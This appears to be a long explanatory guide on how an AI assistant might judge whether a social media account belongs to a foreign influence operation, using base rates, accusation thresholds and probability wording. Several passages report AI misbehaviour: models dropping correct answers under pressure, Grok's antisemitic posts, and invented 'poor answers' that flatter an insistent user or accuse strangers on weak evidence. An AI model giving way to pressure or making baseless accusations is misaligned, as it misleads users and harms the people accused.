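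The first figure is almost certainly too low for an account that argues about politics. Many of the 41 million users rarely post, and Bluesky believes the true number of operation accounts is higher, because its ordinary spam systems may have removed some without labelling them as such. Removals are also rising. Hong (2026), in *Bluesky blocks 8,526 influence accounts over 1 year*, reports another 4,907 between January and late May 2026. The rise could be due to better detection as easily as to more operations.

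Platforms also miss many fake comments and linked accounts. When researchers at the NATO StratCom COE bought fake comments on advertisements, Instagram let through more comments than they had paid for, X let through about 25%, YouTube about 21%, and TikTok none. DiResta recalls that Stanford researchers found 81 China-linked accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them.

X's own disclosures are harder to use. Sunil (2026) reported in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that X suspended 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia before the 2026 midterms. If X has 500 million users, a round number chosen only for illustration, that is 0.003% of them. De Wolfe reported in *Elon Musk's platform X suspends 800 million accounts in one year* that X also told British MPs it had suspended more than 800 million accounts in one year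 for breaking its rules on manipulation. X described a flood of spam, so most of those accounts can't have been part of influence operations in any useful sense.

Older academic estimates are much higher because they answer a different question. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, reviewed several studies and concluded that spam and bot accounts made up 9% to 21% of Twitter, or about 12.5% on average. That includes people selling followers and software that retweets adverts. The estimates also rely on detectors that make mistakes. One of the studies reported a false positive rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 89%. At those error rates, a simple count of flags would find 15% bots on a platform with none. A count can be corrected if the error rates are known:

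true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If this detector flagged 21% of accounts, the true share would be about 8%. Without known error rates, a researcher can get almost any answer by moving the threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil found that 52% of the German parties' followers counted as "bots" at a strict threshold and 67% at the usual one.

The next table applies these base rates to a flag from the detector above and to a textual clue with a likelihood ratio of 2.

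| Base rate | Where it comes from | After a flag | After a textual clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009% | Suspected operations as a share of Bluesky's users | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.09% | The same, if Bluesky found only one in ten | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.17% | Suspected operations as a share of Bluesky's account takedowns | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.9% | Share of users, if Bluesky found only one in a hundred | 14% | 1.7% |
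| 12.5% | Ferrara's average for spam and bots | 72% | 22% |
| 50% | The assumption in Botometer's ordinary score | 95% | 67% |

The same evidence can support an answer of 0.2% or 95%, depending on the base rate. The last two rows use figures about automation and spam, so they don't apply to a question about influence operations. For an unknown account in a political argument, a base rate between 0.1% and 1% looks reasonable, but that range is a judgment, and nobody has measured the actual rate.

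An assistant has good reasons to adjust the base rate. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025. Particular events, such as elections and breaking news, triggered nearly half of them, and Ukraine was the target in 112. An assistant could therefore start with a higher estimate for a new account posting about Moldova's election in the week of the vote than for one posting about gardening. But elections and wars also prompt many real people to post, so the share of accounts that belong to operations rises less than their number.

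The base rate also depends on whether it counts accounts, posts or views. Suppose operations run 0.1% of accounts, and each of those accounts posts ten times as much as a genuine one. They then produce about 1% of posts. If each of their posts gets a twentieth of the usual audience, they get only about 0.05% of views. The share of views is the relevant rate when a user asks about something in their feed. Someone reading the replies under a politician's post may see a higher share, since the Doppelgänger accounts went there to find readers.

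#### When a user is already suspicious

The fact that a user asks about an account is itself evidence about whether it belongs to an operation, because users don't choose accounts to ask about at random. The strength of that evidence depends on how they choose. If users ask about 5% of the operation accounts they come across and 1% of the genuine ones, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the probability that the account belongs to an operation rises from a base rate of 1% to about 5%.

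If users ask about anyone who annoys them, the likelihood ratio may be 1, which means their suspicion is not evidence of an operation. The ratio could be below 1, because an operation that flatters a user's own side is unlikely to annoy them. This fits the partisan errors in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

A large number of complaints is also weak evidence that an account belongs to an influence operation. Bluesky reports that 72.9% of the accounts its users reported in 2025 received more than one report. Some of these accounts had broken the rules repeatedly, while others had posted something controversial or were the target of an organised reporting campaign. An assistant also rarely knows how many other people have asked about an account.

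An assistant should also avoid counting the user's reasons twice. If digits in the account's name made the user suspicious, the assistant shouldn't raise the base rate to reflect that suspicion and then count the digits as separate evidence.

### Several clues from one post

An assistant that multiplies the likelihood ratios of several suspicious clues in a post could make an unjustified accusation based on only a paragraph of text. Three clues with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 8, which raises a probability of 1% to 7%. Four clues with a ratio of 3 each would give 81, which raises the same 1% to 45%.

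Multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent within each group, meaning that one clue doesn't make another more likely among genuine accounts or among operation accounts. Clues from one post are hardly ever independent in this way. Someone who thinks Ukraine wastes Western money will probably also use the same phrases, share the same websites and dislike the same politicians as other people who think so.

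Suppose 10 of 1,000 accounts belong to an influence operation and the other 990 are genuine. A certain storyline is repeated by 8 of the operation accounts and 396 of the genuine ones, so its likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 40%, or 2. A stock phrase also appears in the posts of 8 operation accounts and 396 genuine ones.

- If the two clues were independent, about 6 operation accounts and 158 genuine ones would show both, and an account with both would have a 4% chance of belonging to the operation.
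- If the phrase is simply how people tell that story, the same 8 and the same 396 accounts show both. The probability stays at 2%, and the second clue was worth nothing.

The correct method is to multiply by the ratio for the second clue among accounts that already show the first. In practice, nobody knows that number for a pasted post, so it is safest to treat everything that follows from a person's politics as one clue. A recent creation date, a missing photograph and a low follower count should also count as one clue, because they all describe a new account.

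Evidence of a different kind adds much more. A shared tracking code on two websites has little to do with anyone's opinion of Ukraine, so we can more safely multiply its likelihood ratio by that of the behavioural evidence. This is a good mathematical reason for Smith and colleagues' rule that an attribution should rest on at least two kinds of evidence.

### Why "Russian" is less likely than "fake"

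A specific claim can't be more probable than a broader claim it implies. An account secretly run for a state is also hiding who runs it, so the probability that an account is secretly state-run can't exceed the probability that it is hiding who runs it. It is usually far lower, because most fake accounts have some other purpose.

TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts in 2025 for links to scam centres, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. Around the Philippine midterm election, TikTok shut down three covert influence networks and removed more than a million fake or spam accounts, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*. Even if each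 network had 1,000 accounts, the three networks together would have made up only about 0.3% of the accounts removed around the election.

Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that an account posting about politics is fake. If one in 20 fake accounts like it belongs to an influence operation, the probability that this one does is 4%. One in 20 is far more than Bluesky's takedown figures suggest, but it allows for the account's political content. If half of those operations have a state behind them, the probability that a state is behind this account is 2%. If Russia is responsible for half of the state operations, the claim "this is a Russian account" has a 1% probability of being true.

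The last step is especially uncertain because the mix of countries changes quickly. Google removed 18,532 YouTube channels in the third quarter of 2025, most of them linked to Russia, according to PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* (2025). The entries in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* add up to a similar total, about 18,500, but only about 11% were linked to Russia, and a single Chinese network accounted for half. Roughly half of the bulletin's 158 entries name no country of origin, and several others are clearly domestic, such as 157 channels linked to the United States that supported one American party and criticised another.

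The EEAS figures are weighted more heavily towards Russia because the EEAS concentrates its monitoring on Russia and China. Even so, it attributed 29% of its incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, although it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. So professional analysts with months of data declined to name a country in most of the cases they chose to investigate.

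### How sure an assistant should be before it accuses anyone

Suppose the assistant has to choose between saying "this account belongs to an influence operation" and not saying it. Let *p* be the probability that the account does belong to one, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a miss. The expected costs are:

accusing: (1 − *p*) × *F*

not accusing: *p* × *M*

Accusing is better when its expected cost is lower, so (1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

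*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Gallwitz and Kreil give this rule for an ideal classifier, which minimises the total number of errors, whichever kind they are. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

The threshold and the base rate together determine how strong the evidence must be. A 90% threshold requires final odds above 9 to 1. If the base rate is 1%, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 9 × 99 = 891.

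| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed to pass 90% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81 |
| 1% | 891 |
| 0.1% | 8,991 |

The detector in the worked example has a likelihood ratio of 18. To reach 891 with the same sensitivity, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The imitation method that Schneider and colleagues tested on Reddit trolls had a likelihood ratio of roughly 10, in a test that was easier than real detection. No textual clue in a single post comes close to 891, except something like a link to a known forged website, and even then the person who shared it may have been fooled.

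Some evidence is strong enough to support an accusation. A platform with login records can check whether accounts share devices or addresses, which genuine strangers almost never do. Linvill and Warren's count suggests that more than 99% of the accounts on the corrected congressional list belonged to the Internet Research Agency. An assistant that finds an account on such a list can say with reasonable confidence that it was part of the operation, but should name the platform as its source.

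Nobody has measured the nine-to-one ratio, and no single ratio suits every case. A public reply that names a private person probably needs a higher one, because harassment and legal trouble may follow. A much lower one would do for an anonymous website that copies *Le Parisien*. At exactly 90%, one accusation in ten is still against a genuine account, which is a lot if the assistant makes hundreds.

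### What a missed operation costs

A high threshold means missing real operations, which is a serious argument for a lower one. The strength of that argument depends on what the operations achieve.

Most of the evidence concerns reach, and most operations that investigators have examined reached few people. Most tweets from the six networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms had no likes, though the most successful one had 31,303 engagements. DiResta reports that Darren Linvill, who reconstructed some of the Chinese data-centre network's activity, found essentially no audience for it. The EEAS describes much of the AI-generated material it saw in 2025 as low in quality and organic engagement. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 accounts that urged people to join protests on 25 March. The protests never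 took place, which is consistent with a failed campaign, although Moldovan police had also taken an interest.

Low reach figures may understate how far influence operations spread. Researchers can study only the operations that somebody caught, and some may succeed partly because nobody has noticed them. Good enforcement also accounts for some of the low figures. Bluesky told reporters that operation accounts averaged about 50 views before removal, but it usually removed them within hours of their first post, according to Hong. An account that Bluesky missed would have had much longer to find an audience. Some operations also do better than the average. One of the Iranian networks in 2022 got some pickup on Reddit, where its accounts endorsed left-wing candidates in lower-profile races.

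Evidence that influence campaigns change opinions is weaker than evidence that they reach people. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion at all. An account may have a large audience that already agrees with it, or a small one that includes a few influential people.

Influence operations can do harm without persuading the public. The EEAS describes Chinese efforts to intimidate and harass critics abroad, including the diaspora and their families, into censoring themselves, and such a campaign succeeds if one person stops writing. Bluesky saw operations impersonate journalists and researchers, who then have to deal with words they never wrote. DiResta argues that even failed operations are worth disrupting, because networks left alone can build legitimacy for later use.

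For the threshold, though, *M* is only the part of an operation's harm that an accusation by the assistant would have prevented. Telling one user in a private chat that an account is Russian doesn't remove the account. The platform may find it anyway, and the user could report it without a verdict from the assistant. By contrast, the assistant's words cause most of the harm of a false accusation. That seems a good reason to treat false accusations as considerably worse than misses in most conversations, even for someone who takes foreign influence very seriously.

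#### Does constant doubt protect real operations?

An assistant that always replies "there's no way to know" helps the people who run influence operations. The EEAS argues that Russia and China outsource work to opaque networks partly to preserve plausible deniability. In a sample of about 3,000 of the channels it saw most often, it classed 86% as "state-aligned" without attributing them to a particular actor. If an assistant refused to say anything until it had proof of a state's involvement, the operators who hid their sponsors best would benefit most.

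A good reason not to use one threshold for every claim is that much of what matters about an operation is visible before anyone knows who paid for it. An assistant can say that a news site is a forgery, that a quotation is invented or that 40 accounts posted identical text in the same minute, because each of those claims can be more than 90% likely on its own evidence. It needs much stronger evidence only when it names an account's owner or a government as responsible.

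It is less convincing as an argument for accusing more people. The EEAS's "state-aligned" channels may include people who sincerely agree with Moscow or Beijing, and lowering the threshold would not help an assistant tell them apart from agents. False accusations can also help an operation. As DiResta points out, most operations exploit existing grievances. Calling those grievances foreign propaganda can deepen them.

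### Giving a probability instead of a verdict

The assistant can say that the probability is about 2% and leave the decision to the user, instead of making an accusation or staying silent. A moderator deciding which accounts to examine by hand might act at 5%, because a mistaken check takes only a few minutes, while a journalist who wants to name someone in print might wait for 99%. Both can use the same estimate, and users learn considerably more from it than from being told "it's impossible to know".

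But the number depends on the base rate. For the flag in the earlier table, it is 0.2% if the base rate comes from Bluesky's reported removals, and 14% if we assume Bluesky found only one in a hundred operation accounts. An honest answer may therefore have to give a range or describe only the evidence, such as "this phrase is perhaps twice as common among operation accounts, and most people who use it are genuine", though even "twice" would usually be a guess.

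Stating a probability can harm someone in the same way an accusation does. If an assistant replies publicly that a named person is "30% likely to be a Russian agent", the person's opponents will share the screenshot, and few of them will consider the 70% chance that the person isn't one. This harm occurs even when the figure is perfectly calibrated, so the assistant still needs a threshold for raising the possibility in public. The same formula applies, with *F* now standing for the harm of voicing a suspicion about a genuine user. That harm is smaller than the harm of an outright accusation, so the threshold is lower, but at a base rate of 1% a single suspicious post is very unlikely to reach it.

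## How to write the answer

An assistant should do most of the work on "is this a Russian bot?" before it writes any of the answer. A sensible order is:

1. Settle which of the five questions the user means. Someone who asks "is this real?" about the military aid post may only want to know whether the figure in it is right. In a private chat, the assistant can ask. In a public thread, the user may never come back, so it should answer the likeliest reading.
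2. Take stock of what it can and can't see. A screenshot shows the wording, but usually not where a link leads or who else posted the same thing. The user needs to hear about the gap that matters most, not all of them.
3. Search for a published attribution. The assistant should search separately for the account name, the web domain and a distinctive sentence from the post, because a report may list only one of them.
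4. Assess the claim in the post on its own evidence. Whether the figure is right has almost no bearing on who runs the account.
5. Look for innocent explanations that fit these particular facts. "It might be a real person" fits every account. "They may have copied the paragraph from a campaign's website" is something the user can check.
6. Estimate the probability and say how firm the estimate is.
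7. Tell the user what would change the estimate and how to get it. They could follow a link to its final address, run the profile picture through a reverse image search, or report the account to the platform, whose staff can see its logins.

The assistant should search before it makes an estimate, because a sound report that names the account is much stronger evidence than the wording of one post. But the search can mislead. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a false story. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when the user asks them to look at the evidence again. An assistant could recheck the evidence without being asked before it names anyone.

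The language of the question can also affect the answer. NPR describes research in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. If someone asks in Chinese about a suspected Chinese operation, the assistant should probably search in both Chinese and English.

The answer should put the conclusion first, whatever order the work took. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a late caveat is better than none but doubted that it makes up for several paragraphs of repeated disinformation. Similarly, if the assistant makes an accusation, taking it back in the last line is better than letting it stand but probably doesn't undo the harm.

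### Decline, estimate or give a verdict

After these steps, the account will usually still be unknown, and the assistant will estimate a probability of around 1% that the content is part of an influence operation. The assistant can decline to judge, give the probability with its reasons, or give a plain verdict.

Declining is easiest to justify in a public thread about a private person. Any figure the assistant gives depends on a base rate that nobody has measured, and people will repeat the figure without that warning. Repeated pressure is also less likely to change a firm refusal than an estimate. But a refusal teaches the user nothing, and it protects a real operation as much as it protects everyone else. Refusing also isn't neutral. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda".

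Giving a probability with reasons works best in a private conversation with someone who has a decision to make. The reasons are at least as useful as the number. If the assistant says it raised its estimate because 12 accounts posted the same paragraph, the user can reply that the paragraph came from a union newsletter. The main weakness is false precision, since "1.7%" looks like a measurement when it is mostly a guess.

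A plain verdict is best when the evidence is strong, because hedging can make a settled matter look open. If a news site is a known forgery, the assistant should say so, not that the site "shows some signs of being inauthentic". But an assistant that gives plain verdicts on weak evidence will accuse a lot of innocent people.

The assistant can combine these policies in one answer, for example by giving a plain verdict on a forged website but declining to name a government. If a user asks in private about an unknown account, a rough probability with reasons seems the best default. In public, the assistant should correct the account's claim and decline to speculate about the person behind it.

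### When a plain verdict is right, and whose verdict it is

In April 2017 someone posted on Reddit a fake article made to look like it came from the British newspaper *The Independent*. It claimed that Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, had accused Theresa May of "kissing up to Arab regimes", and its web address misspelled the newspaper's name as "indepnedent". Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, spent the next 22 months tracing the network behind it and named the operation Endless Mayfly. By May 2019 the researchers had found 135 fake articles, 72 domains and 11 false personas, according to Lim's *Attributing Endless Mayfly*.

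If a user sends that link, the assistant can say without hedging that the site is a forgery and the quotation is false. It has to be more careful about saying who was responsible. Citizen Lab concluded with moderate confidence that the operation was "Iran-aligned". The storylines suited Iran, and eight of the ten websites that referred to the fake articles most often shared an IP address or registration details. FireEye, a security company, had phone numbers and registration records that Citizen Lab lacked, and also concluded with moderate confidence that the operation seemed to originate from Iran.

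Citizen Lab did not express higher confidence because it couldn't rule out someone imitating Iran or a third party who sympathised with it, so "Iran's government made this" would overstate the finding. "Citizen Lab concluded with moderate confidence that it was aligned with Iran" is only slightly longer, and the user learns whose judgment it is and how firm it was.

A few checks should come before any borrowed verdict:

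- The report has to name this account or site, not one like it. Accounts change hands, so the date matters too.
- The assistant should look for a later correction, since the congressional list of Russian accounts needed one.
- It should read the passage it is citing. NPR reports research in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources.
- Several announcements may go back to one discovery. Facebook removed accounts linked to Endless Mayfly's publishing network after a tip from FireEye, so the two don't count as fully independent, although Facebook presumably had login data of its own.

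The operators deleted or redirected their fake articles after the articles had attracted some attention. An assistant that opens one of these links today may find nothing or land on a different page, and should not take that as a sign that the link was harmless.

### Probability words and how readers take them

Most answers won't have a published report to rely on and will need words for uncertainty. US intelligence analysts have an official set, in a document called Intelligence Community Directive 203:

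| Phrase | Alternative | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Microsoft asks its own analysts to write "probably" and "likely", with verbs such as "judge" and "assess", but puts no numbers on the words.

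These phrases express likelihood, while confidence depends on how good the evidence is. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An assistant's estimate that an unknown account has a 1% chance of being part of an operation is low-confidence, because it depends on a guess about how common such accounts are. The user needs the estimate to know whether the account is probably genuine, and the confidence level because they might otherwise think the 1% came from an actual count.

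Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may take them as one judgment. Graphika combined the two when it stated "with high confidence" that a shop was "very likely" a supplier of accounts. An assistant can avoid this by giving the reason for its uncertainty instead of a confidence level, as in "about 1 in 100, but that's mostly a guess about how common these accounts are, and it could easily be ten times lower."

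The CIA analyst Sherman Kent described how badly such words can fail in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 Kent's office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent had meant a probability of about 65%. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Publishing a scale helps little unless readers see the numbers as they read. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the directive's phrases and asked what probability each one conveyed. With no guidance, 32% of the answers matched the official meaning. Putting the table behind a link, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference. When the range stood in brackets beside the phrase, 66% of the answers matched, though about a third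 still didn't.

People also tend to interpret phrases for very high or very low probabilities as less extreme than the writer intended. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that readers took "very likely" to mean less likely than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. If people read accusations in the same way, "it's very unlikely that she's a Russian agent" will leave more suspicion than the assistant meant.

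An assistant should therefore put a number beside the word. For small probabilities, it should probably replace the official phrases with something clearer, such as "fewer than 1 in 100", because the lowest step of the scale starts at 1% and the probability for many unknown accounts is lower.

### Empty hedging

A cautious answer can be as useless as an overconfident one if its caveats would apply equally to any account. "It's difficult to know for certain" and "this could be genuine or coordinated" are true of every post on X. "I can't see whether other accounts posted this sentence" identifies specific missing information, which the user may be able to find.

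Many readers will also take "I can't tell" to mean that the chances are about even, when the assistant's estimate may be 1%. In that case, "Probably not" is shorter and more accurate.

Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add qualifications even when the right answer is a simple yes or no. This is one user's impression, but one example, from Claude Opus 5.5, shows a pattern that would do real damage in an answer about a person. The model rejected the literal claim, then called a weaker version plausible. Applied to an accusation, this pattern would produce an answer like "she probably isn't a Russian agent, but she may be amplifying Russian narratives". The second half is a new accusation that has no more evidence than the first and is harder to disprove.

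### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists, as an example of a model error, sharing inaccurate, damaging information about a person that social media might then amplify. A false accusation in reply to a stranger's post fits that description. The remedies it lists include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

The 2025 version also covers leading questions. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question, so "is this a Russian bot?" and "why hasn't X banned this Russian bot?" should get the same facts. The second question assumes the account is a Russian bot, which is usually an unsupported premise. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

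One example in the 2025 text would be a bad guide here. A user says they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side in a debate, and in the approved reply the assistant flips an imaginary coin and gets "YES". That is harmless in a debate about opinions. The example shouldn't apply to whether a stranger works for Russia, which is a question of fact, but a model could easily learn to answer that question the same way.

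On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced the August version of its Model Spec with one organised around five values. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should stay objective unless a user asks it to argue for one side, and that it shouldn't shape its answers to please people.

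The change that helps the accused most is probably a new value called "Act with care". *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that this value covers people who appear in the model's work as well as the user. The article also describes a rule requiring "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. That rule helps the accused less because it sits at the level where users can give instructions, and a user who wants a stranger called a Russian agent would give permission.

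Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Some of the vagueness is deliberate, since OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models still don't always follow the existing rules, and its own evaluation put the later GPT-5 models' compliance in the mid-to-high 80s.

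Anthropic guides Claude more by describing a character than by listing rules. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude should be calibrated, open about how confident it is, and not deliberately vague. On a plain reading, this rules out both an empty hedge and a confident accusation based on one post.

Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude for "political even-handedness", or treating competing viewpoints with equal depth. Claude also shouldn't make political claims without proof, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic asks for comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers to political questions. An even-handed assistant would presumably require the same evidence to call a left-wing account fake as a right-wing one. Anthropic's published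 scores, such as 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, concern how models respond to political issues, so they don't show whether the models apply the same standard of evidence to accounts.

It is harder to establish what xAI tells Grok. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that in November 2025 xAI regularly published the full text of Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. Five months later Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such prompts closely, called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes them for its chat products. Either xAI had stopped publishing them or the two sources used different criteria.

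Published prompts may also be incomplete. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an instruction about not being afraid to offend, but Willison found no such line in the history of the published prompts. In one prompt published that month, xAI told Grok not to avoid making politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It is reasonable to require the same of an accusation, but only if someone defines "well substantiated".

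None of these passages gives a probability above which an assistant may call someone a foreign agent, or below which it should not mention a suspicion. OpenAI's 2025 rules against lying and flattery are defaults that a developer can switch off with explicit instructions. Someone building a partisan app could probably get an assistant that makes accusations more readily than ChatGPT, within OpenAI's usage policies.

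### Five constructed exchanges

All the users, accounts, posts and answers below are invented. The forged *Independent* article is real.

#### One pasted post

In a private chat, a user pastes a post that reads, "We sent Ukraine $500 BILLION while our veterans sleep on the street. Not one more cent." The user asks whether it's a Russian bot. A poor answer:

> This post has several hallmarks of Russian disinformation, including emotional language, a divisive comparison and an anti-Ukraine narrative. I can't be certain, but it is likely part of a coordinated campaign.

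Any angry voter's post could show all three "hallmarks", and "while I can't be certain" doesn't make "likely" any less wrong. A good answer:

> This probably isn't part of an influence operation. Most people who post this kind of thing mean it, and I'd guess that roughly fewer than 2 in 100 accounts like this belong to an operation, Russian or otherwise. I found no report linking this wording to one, but I can only see the text, so I can't tell whether software posted it. The $500 billion figure is wrong. Congress approved about $175 billion in Ukraine-related spending between 2022 and 2024, and some of that money never left the United States. If you send me the account name and any link in the post, I can look further. A link to a fake news site would make me much more suspicious.

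#### A named account, asked in public

Someone tags the assistant under the same post, which comes from an account called Harbour Mum, and asks, "is she a paid Kremlin troll?" A poor answer:

> New account, anonymous, posts mostly about Ukraine. 65% likely to be a pro-Russian troll. Stay vigilant!

The first two clues both fit someone who has just joined, and the 65% has no basis. A good answer:

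> I have no evidence of that. Plenty of people oppose military aid, and these posts don't show that anyone is paying her. The $500 billion figure is wrong. Congress approved about $175 billion between 2022 and 2024.

This answer leaves out the probability given in the private answer, because an opponent could turn even "under 2%" into an accusation. It also doesn't declare her genuine, because the assistant couldn't know that. If a sound report had named the account, the assistant should have said so and credited whoever published it.

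#### A thousand posts with timestamps

A local journalist uploads 1,000 posts about a planned wind farm, from 40 accounts, and asks whether this is a foreign influence operation. A poor answer:

> Yes. The repeated wording and synchronised timing are consistent with a foreign bot network, probably Russian or Chinese, that aims to undermine Western energy policy.

The timing is good evidence of coordination, but the answer uses it to name two countries that nothing in the data points to. A good answer:

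> Twelve of the 40 accounts are almost certainly (above 95%) working together or run by the same person. On four evenings, all twelve posted the same 31-word paragraph within 90 seconds. The other 28 don't show this pattern. I can't tell whether the twelve are hiding who runs them. A residents' group with a scheduling tool would produce the same pattern, so it would help to check whether a local campaign has published that paragraph for people to copy. I see no evidence here of a foreign country's involvement. How did you collect the posts? If you searched for that paragraph, the debate will look more uniform than it was. A few hundred posts about the wind farm from other accounts on the same days would help me compare.

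The firmest statement is about what the data show directly, and the journalist can do something about each of the gaps.

#### A link to a cloned news site

A user sends the link to the fake *Independent* article and asks, "is this legit or is it propaganda?" A poor answer:

> I can't verify whether specific websites are authentic. It's a good idea to consult several reputable outlets and think critically.

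The user did consult someone, and got nothing. A good answer:

> It's a forgery. The address misspells *The Independent*'s name, and the Nick Clegg quotation is fake. Researchers at Citizen Lab exposed the site in 2019 as part of an operation they called Endless Mayfly. They concluded with moderate confidence that the operation was aligned with Iran, but couldn't rule out an imitator or a sympathiser. Whoever sent you the link may not have known it was fake.

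#### The user insists on a yes

Models can give up correct answers under very little pressure. For a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions the models had answered correctly. According to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), all 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give each model's result, so readers can't tell which products are worst.

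Illingworth then ran a small test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. The test used the same three kinds of pressure as the UNESCO researchers: plain disagreement, pretended expertise and made-up evidence. Only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Climate questions have well-documented answers, but a model has little evidence about a stranger's identity, so it may be even easier to push on that.

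Suppose the user with the pasted post replies, "I spent 20 years in military intelligence. It's Russian. Just say yes." A poor answer:

> You're right, and your experience is really valuable here. Yes, this is consistent with a Russian operation.

Nothing about the account has changed since the assistant said "probably not". A good answer:

> I'd still say probably not, but you may have spotted something I missed. Was it the wording, the timing, or another account posting the same thing? If you show me, I may well change my mind.

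An expert's suspicion can be real evidence, but the assistant can't confirm that the user is an expert, and a real expert should be able to explain what they noticed. Made-up evidence is harder to handle because it looks like evidence that should change the answer. If the user says that Microsoft has named the account, the assistant can say that such a report would matter a great deal but that it can't find one, and ask for the link, without confirming in the meantime that the account is part of an operation.

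Whoever runs the suspected account may also pressure the assistant. In a public thread, Harbour Mum may demand that the assistant declare her a real person. The assistant can repeat that it has no evidence against her and correct anything false it said earlier, but it can't vouch for who she is.

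## How to test an assistant against published takedown data

An assistant's answer about a suspicious account can sound sensible and still be wrong, and a developer can't check it without knowing who really ran the account. Takedown datasets are the closest available source for that information. They contain accounts and posts that a platform removed for belonging to an influence operation and then released to researchers. The datasets are old and contain mistakes, and a careless test built on them would reward an assistant for making accusations.

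### What is still available

The largest collection is the archive Twitter opened in October 2018. According to X, it grew to 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts and nine terabytes of images and video. That count seems to leave out the last public batch, because X's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* gives the same totals before adding 3,465 accounts in 2021. Researchers divide the files differently and get different numbers. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, counted more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, while *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) used 42,405 accounts and 56 million posts.

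Researchers who don't already have the archive may no longer be able to get it. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) says that Twitter no longer provides it and refers readers to a copy of X's page saved in September 2024. Researchers who already have the files still use them. For example, *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) analyses 25 million tweets from seven of the campaigns.

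From 2022, Twitter gave new datasets only to approved members of a research consortium. X's rules exclude anyone whose main employer is a company or a government and bar members from sharing the data with outsiders. An AI company would therefore have to let academics run the test.

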